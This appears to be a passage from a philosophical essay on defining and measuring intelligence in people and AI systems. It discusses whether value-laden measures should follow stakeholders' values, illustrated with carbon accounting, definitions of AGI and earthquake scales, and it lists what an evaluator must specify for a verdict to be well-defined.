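Evaluators with different orderings may still share one concept of intelligence, because "gets further up the ordering" means the same thing whichever ordering we use, just as "faster" means the same thing in every frame of reference. Chen argues that "intelligence" should mean the same thing whether we compare people or AI systems. He draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who found that people used "probability" both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run. Carnap separated the two concepts and numbered them, and we could do the same for "intelligence" if evaluators turned out to be using it for several concepts.

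### Should measures follow stakeholders' values?

If a judgment of a machine's intelligence depends on a ranking of outcomes, it matters who chooses the ranking. Philosophers have debated a similar question about measures of well-being, health and the environment. Many now think that scientists should align the value-laden choices in a measure with the values of its stakeholders. Ohnesorge (2025), in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values*, counts a choice as value-laden if the evidence doesn't settle it and it has morally significant consequences. By this definition, deciding which country is responsible for a product's carbon emissions is value-laden, but choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit isn't.

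Suppose country X emits 100 units of carbon, 40 of them to make goods for country Y, and Y emits 80 units to make goods for itself. If we assign emissions to the country that makes the goods, X is responsible for 100 units and Y for 80. If we assign them to the country that uses the goods, X is responsible for 60 and Y for 120. Both methods are purely descriptive, but they could lead governments to very different policies.

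The case for following stakeholders' values is that whoever designs a measure gains power over the people it affects and should use that power legitimately. Britain's statistics office asked the public which measures of well-being mattered to them. Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian went further and had the employees and beneficiaries of a British charity help define well-being and choose the survey questions. Andrew Schroeder would usually follow the general public's values instead, because measures tailored to particular groups could undermine trust in science.

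Blili-Hamelin and colleagues extend this reasoning to AI. Like health and well-being, intelligence is a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. They argue that definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) therefore contain social values, often implicitly. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming humans "at most economically valuable work", which treats other work, such as caring for one's own children, as less important. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested a different test, whether a machine can go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. The Levels of AGI framework leaves out physical tasks. A system that writes excellent legal briefs but has no body could do well by OpenAI's definition and fail Wozniak's test.

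A defender of these definitions can reply that a shared standard doesn't have to be the only correct one. The Levels of AGI framework offers its categories as a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues answer that the best language for one purpose may not be the best for another, and that assessing risks requires deciding which risks matter most. They are right that values affect the choice of a test, but once people have agreed on Wozniak's test, whether a robot makes the coffee doesn't depend on anyone's values.

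Blili-Hamelin and colleagues doubt that stating the values openly is enough. They point to the international climate panel's summaries for policymakers, where 89 percent of government reviews come from developed countries. Even when a choice is disclosed, outsiders often lack the expertise to develop an alternative that suits them better. The researchers want the people AI affects to help define it, perhaps through citizens' assemblies, though they don't propose a referendum on every question.

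Ohnesorge argues that following stakeholders can prevent scientists from measuring something successfully. His example is earthquake size. Early scales measured intensity, meaning the shaking and damage at a particular place. The Rossi-Forel scale had ten levels, with signs ranging from seismograph readings to "general panic". People in earthquake zones helped design such scales and sent in reports, and the resulting maps showed which areas were dangerous.

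But nobody could show that the step from level 3 to level 5 was the same size as the step from 5 to 7, and different signs could put the same earthquake at different levels in the same place. After about a century of work on intensity, seismologists made progress by redefining earthquake size. Charles Richter's magnitude scale of 1935 gave each earthquake a single number based on seismograph readings. Keiiti Aki's later scale measured the moment, which is the area of the fault that slipped multiplied by the distance it slipped and the rigidity of the rock. Equal steps on this scale have a clear physical meaning, and different instruments agree. However, residents can't tell from one number for a whole earthquake which streets are at risk.

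Ohnesorge thinks this creates a dilemma for supporters of alignment, who want both legitimacy and successful quantification but may not be able to have both. If scientists must follow stakeholders' values, and measuring a concept successfully often means redefining it so that it no longer serves those values, then scientists often shouldn't try to quantify the concept.

The best reply to Ohnesorge comes from the later history of his own example, which he reports himself. In this century, seismologists had to revive intensity scales, which are based on residents' reports, to reduce earthquake risk and to understand how a given seismic moment produces shaking at the surface. The two kinds of scale are suited to different questions, and intensity scales remained better for the residents' questions. Ohnesorge can respond that his opponents still have no example of stakeholders' values leading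 to a scale with demonstrably equal steps. Their pilot projects concern well-being and mental health, and people dispute whether such a scale is possible there. He also agrees that measures should serve stakeholders in the long run, but leaves open how to ensure this.

His argument has less force against a ranking of agents, because a ranking doesn't require equal steps. The people an AI system affects can rank the possible outcomes, and an evaluator can then check how high on that ranking each agent's results fall. The dilemma would matter more to researchers looking for a single quantity that explains an agent's successes, as an earthquake's seismic moment helps explain the shaking. They might have to define that quantity without consulting anyone's preferences. Nobody has established that AI systems have such a quantity, since a common factor in test scores could have any of several causes.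 Even if AI systems do have one, someone deciding whether to use a system would still need to know how it affects the things they care about.

### What an evaluator has to state

A verdict is well-defined if two people with the same complete record of what the agents did would have to reach the same answer. How much the evaluator has to state depends on the claim:

- To say which agent got the better outcome, the evaluator has to state how they describe the outcomes, when they observe them and how they rank them.
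- If the agents' results vary, an ordering may not be enough, and the evaluator also needs a utility function or another rule for comparing uncertain results.
- A score in bits also requires a default distribution.
- A claim about general ability requires a list of tasks or environments and their weights. If the weights come from program lengths, the evaluator has to name the reference machine.
- If several people's orderings count, the evaluator has to say whose they are and how to combine them.
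- A claim about intelligence rather than power has to specify what belongs to the agent, such as its hardware and budget, and how the score accounts for the resources it uses.

"The Opus agent did better than the Haiku agent at selling the bicycle, where a higher price is better" is well-defined, and true. "Opus is a better negotiator" is well-defined only once we specify a range of goods and buyers and decide how much buying counts relative to selling. "Opus is more intelligent" leaves almost all of these choices open, so two people could disagree about it without either being wrong about what the agents did.
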